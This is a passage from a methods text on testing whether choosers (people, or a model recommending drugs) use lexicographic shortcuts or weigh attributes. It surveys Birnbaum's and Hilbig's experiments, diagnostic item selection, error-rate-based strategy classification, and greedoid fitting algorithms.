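Overall agreement was 63%, well above chance, but only because Hilbig used equal numbers of each kind of question. With other proportions, the same students' agreement could have been anywhere from 19% to 96%.

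The students might each have used a lexicographic rule with a different order of attributes, so Hilbig assigned each student whichever of the six possible orders best fitted their choices. Agreement with the rule still rose from 27% to 96% as more considerations favoured its choice. Hilbig ran this check after the fact and kept the thresholds fixed, so it doesn't rule out every lexicographic rule.

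### The defenders' reply

In *Postscript*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig answered other critics that people have a toolbox of heuristics, each with a limited range. They argued that people first look for a solution without conflict and use something like the priority heuristic only if they find none. They also objected to comparing a rule that has no adjustable parameters with models that can be tuned to the data, because a good fit after tuning is a poor test. In *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011) later defended three minimum standards for testing heuristics: compare rival models, analyse individuals, and test whether people adapt their choice of heuristic to the task.

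The limited range does not explain Hilbig's result. The heuristic's proposers had restricted it to pairs in which neither gamble is better on everything and the larger expected value is at most twice the smaller, and all 36 of his pairs met those conditions. The heuristic also did worst where the attributes conflicted, which is where its defenders expect people to need it. Their objection to tuning is stronger, and Hilbig's experiment tested no specific rival. In *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, Birnbaum (2010) tested a specific rival, a weighing model with parameters fixed from earlier studies, and examined individual patterns of answers. Neither study tested whether people switch heuristics to suit the task. The toolbox view is hard to refute until someone specifies in advance which heuristic people will use when, and Brandstätter and his co-authors acknowledged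 that this work remained to be done.

### One attribute against all the others

The most direct design pairs an option that is better only on the most important attribute with one that is better on all the others. For the drug model, this could be a slightly safer drug against one that works far better and costs less. A lexicographic rule selects the safer drug, and tallying selects the other. A weighted sum also selects the other if its advantages in effectiveness and cost together outweigh the difference in safety. If the tester doesn't know which attribute comes first, the test needs repeating with each attribute in that position, because a model that puts cost first would choose the cheaper drug here and look compensatory.

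Birnbaum ran this design with 238 students. One question offered a choice between a 10% chance of $100 (otherwise nothing) and a 10% chance of $98 (otherwise $20). In the first round, 89% took the second, safer gamble. Another question kept the lowest prizes at $0 and $20 but made everything else favour the riskier gamble, with a 99% chance of $100 against a 10% chance of $22. Anyone choosing by the lowest prize should have taken the safer gamble again, but only 19% of the students took it.

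Similar questions tested the chance of winning and the top prize. Birnbaum worked out the answers that each of 480 lexicographic semiorders predicts for all eight questions, covering every order of attributes and every relevant range of thresholds. Of the 119 students who gave the same answers in two rounds, 96 gave the pattern that his weighing model had predicted, which none of the semiorders predicts. Only 15 gave a pattern that any of the semiorders predicts.

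The weighing model was also needed to choose the prizes, because a question on which lexicographic rules predict no reversal can't test them if the weighing model predicts none either. But the prizes that make reversals likely also make one option much better than the other. A 99% chance of $100 has about five times the expected value of the alternative, a ratio far outside the range in which the priority heuristic's proposers claimed it applies. The result therefore counts more against lexicographic rules as a general account of choice than against the priority heuristic in particular.

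### Raising the opposing advantage in steps

The tester can replace the single lopsided question with a series that keeps the safety gap fixed and raises the other drug's success rate from 45% to 50%, 55% and so on, until the recommendation flips or the rate reaches 100%. If the model uses a weighted sum, the recommendation flips once, and the flip point shows how much extra benefit outweighs the safety gap. Under a lexicographic rule that puts safety first, the recommendation never flips, though without a flip the tester learns only a lower limit on the weight of safety. Tallying never produces a flip either, because it counts which drug is better on each attribute and ignores the size of the lead.

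A flip does not prove a trade-off, because a model that requires a success rate of at least 60% and otherwise picks the safer option also flips once, at 60%. Repeating the series with a wider safety gap distinguishes the two rules, since the flip point rises under a weighted sum but stays at 60% under a cutoff.

Birnbaum used such a series with 231 students, who chose between a gamble and a sure $10, $20, $30 or $50. Someone using the priority heuristic would take a sure $10 over any chance between 10% and 90% of winning $100, because they would decide by the lowest prize. The students' flip point instead depended heavily on the chance of winning. When the sure amount was $30, 91% preferred it to a 10% chance of $100, 41% to a 50% chance and 11% to a 90% chance.

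### Changing the size of a difference but not its direction

A tester can also change how much better one option is on an attribute without changing which option is better on it. This has no effect under tallying or a plain lexicographic rule. Under a lexicographic semiorder, the choice can change when the difference crosses a threshold, which doesn't depend on the other attributes. Under a weighted sum, the difference at which the choice changes does depend on them, so varying the differences on two attributes together helps tell these two rules apart.

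In one such test, 242 students chose between two gambles, each with two equally likely prizes. The safer gamble paid $50 or $40, and the riskier one's prizes varied. The table gives the share who chose the safer gamble.

| Riskier gamble's lowest prize | Its top prize is $51 | Its top prize is $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 94% | 56% |
| $25 | 91% | 19% |

The safer gamble always has the better lowest prize, and the riskier one has the better top prize. Improving either prize alone did not move a majority to the riskier gamble, but improving both did. Of the students, 92 switched only when both prizes improved, as Birnbaum's weighing model had predicted. Another 80 switched whenever the top prize rose to $100, which fits a lexicographic rule that compares the top prizes first and ignores a $1 difference.

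Even the 92 are not conclusive. A student might look at the lowest prize first, ignoring differences under $20, and then at the top prize, ignoring differences under $5. Facing $51 or $25, this student finds no difference large enough to count and guesses. Half the time, the guess matches the answer of someone who weighs both prizes. The tester has to work through all the thresholds to notice this.

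Another of Birnbaum's tests avoids the problem by changing the odds and the lowest prizes. This time, a change can give the safer gamble an advantage it did not have before. At first, 11% of people took the safer gamble. Worsening the riskier gamble's odds raised this to 33%. Lowering both gambles' lowest prizes instead, the riskier one's by more, raised it from 11% to 22%. Making both changes raised it to 79%. Under any lexicographic semiorder, a person who takes the safer gamble after both changes would also have taken it after at least one of them alone. At most 33% + 22% = 55% could then have taken it after both, even if people switched between such rules from question to question. Pooled answers are therefore enough for this test to reject even a mixture of these rules.

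### Making an attribute equal

If two drugs cost the same, raising both prices equally should not affect the choice of someone who compares attributes one at a time. Nor should it affect a choice made by tallying or a weighted sum, because both totals change by the same amount. It can affect the choice if the chooser multiplies attributes, as in calculating an expected value, or if the shared price crosses a cutoff.

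Birnbaum asked 153 students to choose between a gamble with prizes of $95 and $5 and a safer one with prizes of $55 and $20. The chance of the higher prize was always the same in both gambles. As it rose from 1% to 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, the share taking the safer gamble fell from 83% to 71%, 49%, 22% and 17%. These answers contradict lexicographic rules and any weighted sum that treats prizes and chances as separate attributes. The priority heuristic predicts the safer gamble at both 10% and 90%, since both pairs fall within its 2:1 limit.

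Equalising the top attribute also provides a control. If the drug model ignores success rates even when both drugs are equally safe, it may have failed to trade safety for a higher success rate only because it does not respond to success rates at all. If it picks the more effective drug, it can use success rates, and safety must have been overriding them when the drugs differed in safety.

The table summarises the rules' predictions for choices with at least three attributes, where one option leads on the top attribute and its rival leads on all the others.

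| Rule | Choice between the two | Rival's lead raised in steps | Top attribute's gap shrunk | Level of an equal attribute changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | Rival, if its combined lead is large enough | Flips where the totals cross | Flips where the totals cross | No effect |
| Tallying | Rival | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Lexicographic | Leader on the top attribute | No effect | No effect until the gap is zero | No effect |
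| Lexicographic semiorder | Leader on the top attribute, if the gap reaches the threshold | No effect while the gap reaches the threshold | Flips at the threshold | No effect |
| Elimination by aspects | Varies between repetitions | Odds change only at a cutoff | Odds change only at a cutoff | No effect unless it crosses a cutoff for one option only |
| Conjunctive screen | Depends on the cutoffs | Changes only at a cutoff | Changes only at a cutoff | Both options may start to pass or fail |

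### Selecting questions systematically

Picking questions by hand gets difficult with more than two or three candidate rules. Jekel and colleagues' method, Euclidean Diagnostic Task Selection, scores every possible question by how far apart the rules' predictions are.

The first step is to list the possible questions. Four yes/no cues give 240 pairs of options, or 120 if A against B and B against A count as one pair. Jekel and colleagues then treat pairs as the same if they differ only in the cue values that both options share, which leaves 40 patterns. (Each cue favours A, B or neither, which gives 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 combinations. Removing the one in which no cue favours either option leaves 80, and ignoring the order of A and B halves that to 40.) Going from 120 pairs to 40 patterns assumes that shared values don't affect the choice, which was false for Birnbaum's gambles.

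Next, the tester works out what each rule predicts for each pattern. A choice of A counts as 1, a choice of B as 0 and a guess as .5. If the experiment also records decision times or confidence, the tester rescales each rule's predictions for those measures to run from 0 to 1. These steps require exactly specified rules, which are not always available. For example, *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (2025) supplies formal definitions of the heuristic's "minimum" and "maximum" outcomes for gambles that mix gains and losses, because earlier work had defined them only in words.

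The third step measures the distance between each two rules *k* and *o* on each pattern *i*:

$$d_i(k,o)=\sqrt{\sum_{p}\left(x_{kp,i}-x_{op,i}\right)^2}$$

Here *x<sub>kp,i</sub>* is rule *k*'s prediction on measure *p*. When choices are the only measure, the distance is 1 if the rules pick opposite options, .5 if only one guesses, and 0 if they agree. The tester rescales the distances for each pair of rules to run from 0 to 1, so that no pair dominates the average.

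The tester then averages each pattern's distances over all pairs of rules, ranks the patterns by this average and selects the top ones (six in Jekel and colleagues' simulation). Next, the tester checks that, for each pair of rules, at least one selected pattern separates the two well (a score of .75 or more in the simulation). If any pair fails, the tester either replaces the lowest-ranked selected patterns with the next ones on the list until every pair passes, or lowers the threshold.

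Two patterns show why the final check is needed. The weighted additive rule weights each cue by how far its validity exceeds .5, because a cue with a validity of .5 is no better than a coin toss. The four cues have validities of .80, .70, .60 and .55, so their weights are .30, .20, .10 and .05.

| Cues favouring A | Cues favouring B | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
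| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | B | A | A (.35 to .30) |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | B | A | B (.30 to .25) |

Both patterns have an average score of 2/3 for these three rules, but the tester needs both because the first cannot separate tallying from the weighted additive rule and the second cannot separate take-the-best from the weighted additive rule. The first is also the only one of the 40 patterns on which take-the-best and the weighted additive rule pick opposite options, and a random draw of six patterns would include it only 15% of the time.

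### How much selection helps

Jekel and colleagues tested the method on simulated choosers whose rule they knew. Each chooser followed take-the-best, an equal-weight rule, the weighted additive rule, random guessing or a network model in which cues and options strengthen or weaken each other until the network stabilizes. The choosers answered six patterns ten times each and made errors on 10% to 25% of the 60 questions. The simulation also varied the cue validities, the noise in decision times and confidence, and the method of selecting patterns. There were 252 choosers per condition and 544,320 cases in total. The table shows how often the analysis identified the correct rule, with ties counting as failures.

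| Data used | Best-ranked patterns | Random patterns | Middle-ranked patterns | Low-ranked patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 76.1% | 41.6% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Choices and times | 93.4% | 80.5% | 63.6% | 35.5% |
| Choices, times and confidence | 92.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 80.7% |

Choices on the middle- and low-ranked patterns identified a chooser's rule no better than guessing at random among the five rules, which would succeed 20% of the time. Even with the best patterns, choices alone failed to identify the rule used by nearly a quarter of the choosers. The weighted additive rule was the hardest to identify.

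Real choosers may be even harder to classify, because they may use rules that aren't on the list, whereas every simulated chooser used a listed one. A set of questions that separates five rules well may be useless for detecting a sixth.

### The price of unusual questions

Diagnostic questions are unusual almost by definition. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should instead use representative sampling, in which tasks appear as often as they do in the environment of interest. Jekel and colleagues accept that this is necessary for some purposes. Nobody should conclude from a set of trick questions that people judge badly in general, for example. (Their own "representative" condition gave every pattern the same chance, because they didn't know how often each occurs in life.)

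Unusual questions can also change the behavior the tester is trying to measure. If they make a shortcut awkward or its drawbacks obvious, people will use it less than they normally do, and the tester will underestimate how common it is. This is a serious concern if conflict between attributes makes people trade them off more, as *Correlation Conflict and Choice* predicted. Mixing the diagnostic questions with ordinary ones may help, and there is usually time for both, since a person can answer 60 questions in 5 to 15 minutes. If the questions have to be representative, Jekel and colleagues recommend recording other data as well as choices. In their simulation, this cut the disadvantage of random patterns from 34.5 percentage points to 3.6.

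A set of diagnostic questions does not show how often the rule matters in ordinary use. A model might follow a safety-only rule on every diagnostic item and still give the same advice as a weighted sum would in 99% of real cases. To find out, the tester can apply both rules to a sample of real cases and count the disagreements, which requires no further answers from the model. The tester should give more weight to disagreements with higher stakes, because even a rare one can do great harm. Disagreements may also become more common if someone who knows the model's rule seeks out cases where it fails.

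## Classifying one chooser's rule from noisy answers

A single answer to a diagnostic question is weak evidence of the chooser's rule if the chooser makes mistakes. Someone who decides by take-the-best may misread a cue or press the wrong key, and a language model usually generates its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Psychologists call such random slips execution errors. To allow for them, the tester asks each kind of diagnostic question many times and finds the rule that, combined with a constant error rate, best explains the answers. Bröder and Schiffer proposed a widely used method for this in 2003.

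### Three item types and one error rate

An item type is a group of questions with the same pattern of cue values. *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* (Moshagen and Hilbig, 2011) reproduces three item types from Bröder and Schiffer's work, each with four yes/no cues. The table lists the most valid cue first and uses 1 for yes and 0 for no. The c  validities are .90, .80, .70 and .60, and subtracting .5 from each, as before, gives weights of .4, .3, .2 and .1.

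| Item type | Option A | Option B | Weighted additive | Tallying | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1110 | 0101 | A (.9 to .4) | A (3 to 2) | A |
| 2 | 1000 | 0110 | B (.5 to .4) | B (2 to 1) | A |
| 3 | 1110 | 0111 | A (.9 to .6) | Guess (3 to 3) | A |

Type 2 separates take-the-best from the other two rules, and type 3 separates tallying from the weighted additive rule. All three rules pick A on type 1, so type 1 helps distinguish them from pure guessing.

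The method assumes that the chooser sticks to one rule and slips at the same rate, *e*, on every item type. Where a rule predicts a guess, the chance of picking A is .5. This gives the following probabilities of choosing A:

| Rule | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 1 − *e* | *e* | 1 − *e* |
| Tallying | 1 − *e* | *e* | .5 |
| Take-the-best | 1 − *e* | 1 − *e* | 1 − *e* |
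| Guessing | .5 | .5 | .5 |

(The rows for tallying and take-the-best follow a correction by Hilbig and Moshagen, in *Erratum to Generalized outcome-based strategy classification*. Anyone who copies the equations from the original article's appendix will test the wrong predictions for these two rules.)

The tester then calculates how likely each rule makes the observed answers. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, writes this likelihood for rule *k* as

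$$L_k=\prod_{j}\binom{n_j}{m_{jk}}(1-e_k)^{m_{jk}}\,e_k^{\,n_j-m_{jk}}$$

where *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of questions of type *j* and *m<sub>jk</sub>* is the number of answers that match the rule's prediction. The error rate that makes the answers most likely is simply the share of answers that don't match, leaving out any item type on which the rule predicts a guess.

A rule with an adjustable error rate can fit more patterns than pure guessing can, so the method charges for it. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

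$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln L+f\ln N$$

with *f* the number of adjustable parameters and *N* the number of answers. The lowest BIC wins. Researchers also set a limit on the error rate, usually 30% or 40%, because a rule that the chooser breaks almost half the time explains very little. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, for example, counted people as guessing if their best-fitting rule needed an error rate of 40% or more.

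The method works well when its assumptions hold. Moshagen and Hilbig simulated 1,000 choosers for each of the three rules, with 30 questions per item type and a 10% error rate. The method found the right rule for 99.6% of weighted additive choosers, 97.9% of tallying choosers and all take-the-best choosers.

### A chooser who picks A 80, 70 and 60 times

Suppose a chooser answers 100 questions of each type and picks A 80 times on type 1, 70 times on type 2 and 60 times on type 3. Take-the-best predicts A on all three types, so 20 + 30 + 40 = 90 of the 300 answers are errors, a rate of 30%. The weighted additive rule predicts A on types 1 and 3 but not on type 2, so 20 + 70 + 40 = 130 answers are errors, a rate of 43%.

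| Rule | Answers that match | Error rate | Misfit (G²) | G² plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 210 of 300 | 30% | 9.7 | 15.4 |
| Weighted additive | 170 of 300 | 43% | 53.7 | 59.4 |
| Tallying | 110 of 200 | 45% | 57.0 | 62.7 |
| Guessing | none predicted | 50% (fixed) | 59.0 | 59.0 |

The last column ranks the rules exactly as BIC does, because G² differs from −2 ln *L* by the same amount for every rule. Each rule with an error rate to estimate has a penalty of ln 300, about 5.7. Take-the-best ranks first by a wide margin, and with an error limit of 40%, the tester would classify the chooser as a take-the-best user.

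But take-the-best with a constant error rate does not fit these answers. G² compares the observed counts, *O*, with the counts *E* that the rule leads the tester to expect:

$$G^2=2\sum O\ln\frac{O}{E}$$

At an error rate of 30%, take-the-best predicts 70 choices of A and 30 of B on every item type. Type 2 matches exactly and adds nothing. The other two give

$$G^2=2\left[\left(80\ln\tfrac{80}{70}+20\ln\tfrac{20}{30}\right)+\left(60\ln\tfrac{60}{70}+40\ln\tfrac{40}{30}\right)\right]=2\,(2.57+2.26)\approx 9.7$$

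There are three observed proportions and one estimated error rate, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the chooser followed take-the-best with a constant error rate, G² would exceed 5.99 5% of the time and reach 9.7 less than 1% of the time. By the usual standard, the tester should reject take-the-best even though it fits better than every rival on the list.

The problem shows in where the mismatches fall, because slips should be spread evenly, while a wrong rule produces more mismatches on some questions than on others. Counting the matching answers would not have revealed it, because a chooser who picks A 70 times on each item type also matches take-the-best in 210 of 300 answers but has a misfit of zero.

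Moshagen and Hilbig describe a real case of this. When people judge which of two cities is larger and have heard of only one, they often pick the familiar one more than 80% of the time. They must be using something else they know, because they tend to pick the familiar city when it really is larger and the other city when it is not, even though their choices look like a simple rule with a few slips.

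The misfit doesn't show which rule the 80-70-60 chooser used. The chooser may have added up weighted cues, using different weights from the tester's. With weights of 2, 0.2, 1 and 1.6, A's weighted lead is 1.4 on type 1, 0.8 on type 2 and 0.4 on type 3. If these leads are the log-odds of choosing A, as in a logit choice model, the chooser picks A 80%, 69% and 60% of the time. Such a chooser trades cues off on every question, even though the method's best candidate was a shortcut.

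### Rules missing from the list

Some rule on the list always fits best, even if the chooser used none of them. Moshagen and Hilbig simulated 1,000 choosers who went through the cues in order and picked the first option to collect three positive values. These choosers pick A on types 1 and 3 and guess on type 2, where neither option reaches three positive values.

The standard method classified about 85% of these choosers, all wrongly: 43% as weighted additive and 42% as take-the-best. The split was nearly even because answers on type 2 were coin tosses. Take-the-best fitted better when A happened to come up more often, and the weighted additive rule fitted better when B did. The average error rate was around 23% (10% on two item types and about 50% on the other), below the 30% limit that Moshagen and Hilbig used. A researcher could not have spotted the mistakes from the fit statistics either,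 because in over 99% of these cases the best rule beat the runner-up by a margin that statisticians count as positive evidence.

Testing each rule's own fit before comparing the rules solved most of this. The test correctly left 95.5% of the choosers unclassified, but it also rejected a small share, between 6% and 10%, of choosers who had used a rule on the list.

Even when take-the-best fits a person's answers well, other rules can fit them equally well. Any weighted sum in which cue 1 counts for more than cues 2 and 3 together, and more than cue 4, also picks A on all three item types. Glöckner therefore treats the number of people classified as take-the-best users as an upper limit on how many actually use it.

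### Errors that grow as options get closer

The method's main weakness is its assumption of a constant error rate, which suits a chooser who calculates two totals and occasionally presses the wrong key. But people usually find close decisions harder. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee found that the chance of accepting a gamble rose gradually, in an S-shaped curve, as the prize grew. Someone who weighs the cues and finds close decisions harder will make few errors on type 1, where the weighted lead is .5, and many on type 2, where it is .1.

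In the 2014 article that the erratum corrects, Hilbig and Moshagen simulated such choosers. With *d* as A's weighted lead, the probability of choosing A was

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-4d)}$$

This gives 88% on type 1, 40% on type 2 and 77% on type 3, so the chooser departs from the weighted additive rule 12%, 40% and 23% of the time. The original method had recovered about 99% of weighted additive choosers when their errors were constant at 10%. With these varying error rates, it recovered fewer than 30%. It left 67% unclassified, because the rule no longer fitted or needed too many errors, and assigned the remaining few to tallying or take-the-best. The fit test that protects against missing rules therefore excludes many people who do weigh the cues.

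Their repair was to require an order among the error rates instead of equality:

$$e_1\le e_3\le e_2\le .5$$

The rule allows more errors when the weighted totals are closer, but it does not specify how many more. To keep the error rates in that order, the tester estimates *e*<sub>2</sub> and two fractions between 0 and 1, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, then sets *e*<sub>3</sub> = *r*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> and *e*<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>3</sub>. A chooser who picks A 80, 40 and 70 times out of 100 has error rates of .20, .40 and .30, which fit perfectly when *r*<sub>2</sub> is .75 and *r*<sub>1</sub> is .67. The 80-70-60 chooser cannot pass as weighted additive, because choosing A 70 times on type 2 means an error rate of .70.

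BIC is unsuitable for judging such a model, since it only counts parameters. The ordered model has three error rates, as many as a model in which each can take any value, yet it allows only one forty-eighth of the possible combinations. Hilbig and Moshagen replaced BIC with a criterion based on minimum description length, which prefers the model that allows the shortest description of the data. One version is normalized maximum likelihood, which Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or “error”?*, define as

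$$\text{NML}=\frac{L(\text{best fit to the observed data})}{\sum_{x}L(\text{best fit to data set }x)}$$

The sum runs over every data set the experiment could have produced. A model that could have fitted almost any of them has a large denominator, so even a close fit to the observed data gives it a low score.

The ordinary G² test doesn't work with order constraints, so Hilbig and Moshagen added a baseline model with three unrestricted error rates. If the method selects the baseline, it leaves the chooser unclassified. In a new simulation with 30 questions per item type, the method with the baseline identified 96.8% of choosers correctly. It also left unclassified 99.9% of choosers who tallied all the cues except the most valid one, a rule that wasn't on the list of candidates. Without the baseline, the method misclassified all of them.

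They then tested 79 people, who chose between fictitious products on the basis of four expert ratings and answered 32 questions of each type. The original method left more than a third of them unclassified. The repaired method left only three people unclassified and assigned 87% to a version of the weighted additive rule. But in this design, the criterion was reliable only with at least 27 questions per item type. In simulations, 30 questions were enough to tell constant errors from ordered ones correctly in 85% of cases, and 100 questions in 96%.

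The extra tolerance makes shortcuts harder to detect, because someone who uses elimination by aspects, which draws cues at random, can now be misclassified as a weigher. On type 1, cues 1 and 3 favour A and cue 4 favours B, so someone using elimination by aspects picks A with probability .6/.7. The same calculation for the other item types gives choice probabilities very close to those of Hilbig and Moshagen's simulated weighers.

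| Chance of choosing A | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive, more errors on close calls | 88% | 40% | 77% |
| Elimination by aspects, no errors | 86% | 44% | 80% |

The second row also satisfies the order constraint, so the repaired method would normally classify a perfect user of elimination by aspects as someone who weighs the cues and makes mistakes. Adding elimination by aspects to the list would help only if the tester also asked many more questions or chose other item types.

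Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) studied this confusion in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, using job candidates rated from 1 to 9 on three to five attributes. They simulated choosers who decided each question on one attribute, drawn at random according to its weight. A regression on these choosers' choices gave almost the same weights as for choosers who computed a weighted average.

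Accuracy can rule out the simplest version, in which a chooser relies on one randomly drawn cue. Such choosers picked the candidate with the higher weighted average only 73% of the time with three attributes, while people in an earlier experiment did so about 85% of the time. On the item types above, elimination by aspects would agree with the weighted additive rule about 74% of the time. Hilbig and Moshagen's participants gave the statistically best answer 90% of the time on average, so few of them can have relied on one randomly drawn cue.

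A small change removes most of that evidence. If choosers skip any attribute on which the candidates differ by less than three points and draw another, their accuracy rises to 83%. When Atun and colleagues compared these choices with weighing and take-the-best, the choices looked more like weighing in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the number of attributes. They then used response times to separate the two.

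### Slips or changes of rule

Answers can also vary because the chooser changes rules. Davis-Stober and Brown give the example of a diner who orders the cheapest meal on some days and the best one on others, neither by mistake. They compared three accounts of a person's varying answers: one rule with an error rate of at most 3%, one rule with an error rate of at most 20%, and a mixture of rules with no errors.

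When a chooser mixes rules, the chance of choosing A is the average of the rules' predictions, weighted by how often the chooser uses each. Suppose take-the-best picks A and tallying picks B on two types of item. A take-the-best user who slips 15% of the time chooses A 85% of the time on both types. So does someone who never slips but switches to tallying for 15% of the questions. The answers are equally likely under both accounts, and each account has one adjustable number, so the two get the same BIC score. Normalized maximum likelihood gives the account with slips a better score, but only for being simpler, since an error rate capped at 20% can fit fewer patterns of answers than a mixture in any proportion.

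The choice of account can change a finding. In Tversky's experiment with gambles, six of eight students appeared to choose in circles. When Davis-Stober and Brown reanalysed the choices, a circular rule with errors was the best account for only two of the eight. For the other six, the best account was a mixture of rules that are never circular on any one occasion.

If a chooser keeps each rule for a long stretch instead of switching at random, the order of the answers provides extra information. *Tracking subjects’ strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution* presents a method for estimating the probability of each candidate rule after every choice. In *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning*, Hough, Gluck and Lee build on models that use choices and other behaviour to infer which rules people use and when they switch.

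### Probabilities instead of a single winner

In Bayesian versions of the method, the tester gives each rule a prior probability, averages the rule's likelihood over a range of plausible error rates, and uses the result to update that probability. *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions*, by Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen, describes Lee's 2016 version, in which the tester selects the rule with the highest probability given the data. Hierarchical models estimate individuals and the group together. *Using hierarchical Bayesian methods to examine the tools of decision-making* (Lee and Newell, 2011) shows how such models can describe differences in how people search for cues and when they stop.

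A rule's high probability is easy to misread because it depends on which other candidates are on the list. If the four rules in the 80-70-60 example have equal prior probabilities and every error rate up to 50% is equally likely, take-the-best has a probability above 99.9999%. Adding a baseline whose three error rates can each take any value, with the same prior probability as each rule, lowers that to about 43% for the same answers. The fit test rejected take-the-best, but normalized maximum likelihood still puts it slightly ahead of the baseline if the rule's error rate is capped at 50%, so a baseline can be a weaker safeguard than the fit test.

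### What the method finds in people

When all the information is in plain view, most people appear to weigh it. In a study by Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen (2017, *From information processing to decisions*), 104 people answered 40 questions for each of four item types. The candidate rules included a version of take-the-best in which errors become more common as the chooser has to go through more cues. This version was the best fit for only three people. The two versions of the weighted additive rule, with constant and with ordered errors, together accounted for 78% of people, and the two versions of take-the-best for 9%. These totals were the same under normalized maximum likelihood and the Bayesian criterion, although which version of the weighted additive rule was more common depended on the criterion.

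People's choices fit take-the-best more often when information is expensive. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews experiments in which people picked shares and paid for each cue they looked at. When cues were expensive, the choices of about 65% of people were compatible with take-the-best. People could buy the cues only in order of validity, which probably encouraged the rule, and some may have cared more about avoiding payment than about making a good decision. In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, Newell and Shanks also found more use of take-the-best when information cost more, along with large differences between people.

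To test whether people bought few cues just to save money or because it paid off overall, Bröder and his colleagues kept the price of cues the same and varied whether buying more of them paid off. Across 11 experimental conditions, the share of people classified as take-the-best users rose with the rule's relative payoff, with a correlation of .83. But when the payoffs changed after 80 questions, most people kept using the same rule, even after a hint.

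Time pressure also seems to push people towards shortcuts, but much of the evidence concerns how they search for information. Bröder and Newell report that Rieskamp and Hoffrage confirmed earlier results by Payne and colleagues: hurried people look at less information and compare options one attribute at a time. People can still weigh attributes when they choose quickly. In an earlier experiment that Atun and colleagues describe, people chose between job candidates in under two seconds on average, and a weighted average explained the choices of about 60% of them better than take-the-best did.

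A demanding second task can make take-the-best less common or more common, depending on whether people have to recall the cues from memory. In one of Bröder and Schiffer's experiments, take-the-best paid slightly better than weighing, and 60% of people used it. Only 26% did among those who also had to count how often the number nine came up in a stream of digits. They could apparently still weigh the cues, but the extra task kept them from noticing that a simpler rule paid more. When people had to recall the cues from memory, a demanding second task made take-the-best more common. The effort of recalling a cue seems to discourage people from looking it up, just as having to pay for it does.

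Shortcuts were more common in a study of political preferences, where no answer is correct. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, asked people to choose between pairs of immigrants, Senate candidates and climate policies, with 30 questions on each topic. Their Bayesian model estimated each person's rule, attribute weights and favoured attribute values. Take-the-best was the most common classification, at 54% when the options differed on every attribute and 45% when they could tie on some. The weighted additive rule came next, at 30% and 40%. For between two thirds and three quarters of people, the classification changed between topics.

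Some of those changes may be classification errors, since 30 questions are few for estimating both a rule and a set of weights. Estimating the weights also makes the high share of take-the-best harder to interpret, because a weighted additive rule with steep enough weights can fit the choices of a consistent take-the-best user. A Bayesian comparison will still tend to favour take-the-best for such a person, because the weighted additive rule spreads its probability over many sets of weights that would have produced other choices. The 54% therefore includes anyone whose most important attribute outweighed all the others on the questions asked, whether or not that person considered the rest.

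## Algorithms that search for the rule in choice data

Classifying a chooser's rule is easier when the tester knows the details of each candidate, such as the order in which take-the-best checks the cues. In matters of taste, cues have no validities that could set this order. The tester may also not know where the chooser's cutoffs lie, or whether the chooser follows a lexicographic rule at all. An algorithm can search the choices for all of this, but the number of candidates grows very fast with the number of cues. Nine cues have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, and sixteen have about 21 trillion. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) reports that Martignon and Hoffrage tried all the orders of nine cues to find the one that best predicts which of two German cities is larger, and that their computer took two days.

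### Fitting a lexicographic rule to a ranking

Yee and colleagues looked for the rules people use to rank smartphones. They assumed that a person goes down a list of aspects, such as "is a BlackBerry" or "costs $499", and accepts or rejects each one. Phones with an accepted aspect move ahead of phones without it, phones with a rejected aspect move behind, and the next aspect sorts any phones that are still tied. They call this rule *lexicographic by aspects*. It is more flexible than a lexicographic rule that finishes with one attribute before starting the next, because the person can put BlackBerrys first, then reject expensive phones, then come back to sort the other brands. Elimination by aspects with a fixed order is the special case in which every aspect on the list is rejected. With 16 aspects, each accepted or rejected, there are about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible lists.

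If the person follows such a list without error, a simple procedure finds one that fits:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Add any aspect that, in this position, doesn't put two phones in the opposite order from the person's ranking.
3. Repeat until the aspects run out or every remaining one would contradict the ranking.

The procedure never has to undo a step. When it has built a list and some longer list also fits the ranking, it can extend its own list with the first aspect on the longer list that is missing from the shorter one. Everything before that aspect on the longer list is already on the shorter one, so any two phones still tied at the end of the shorter list are also tied when the longer list reaches the aspect. The aspect orders those phones correctly on the longer list, so it will also do so when added to the end of the shorter one. An early choice therefore can't block a complete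 list, and if the procedure gets stuck, no complete list fits. Mathematicians call a collection of lists with this property a greedoid. For 16 aspects, the procedure needs at most 272 checks.

Real rankings almost never fit perfectly, since a single slip can be enough to spoil the fit. The task is then to find the list that contradicts the fewest pairs in the ranking. Yee and colleagues proved a fact that makes this manageable. An aspect decides only those pairs that are tied on everything before it, and whether a pair is tied depends on which aspects came before, but not on their order. This allows a method called dynamic programming, which solves small versions of the problem first and builds on the answers:

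$$J(S)=\min_{i\in S}\left[\,J(S\setminus i)+c(S\setminus i,\;i)\,\right]$$

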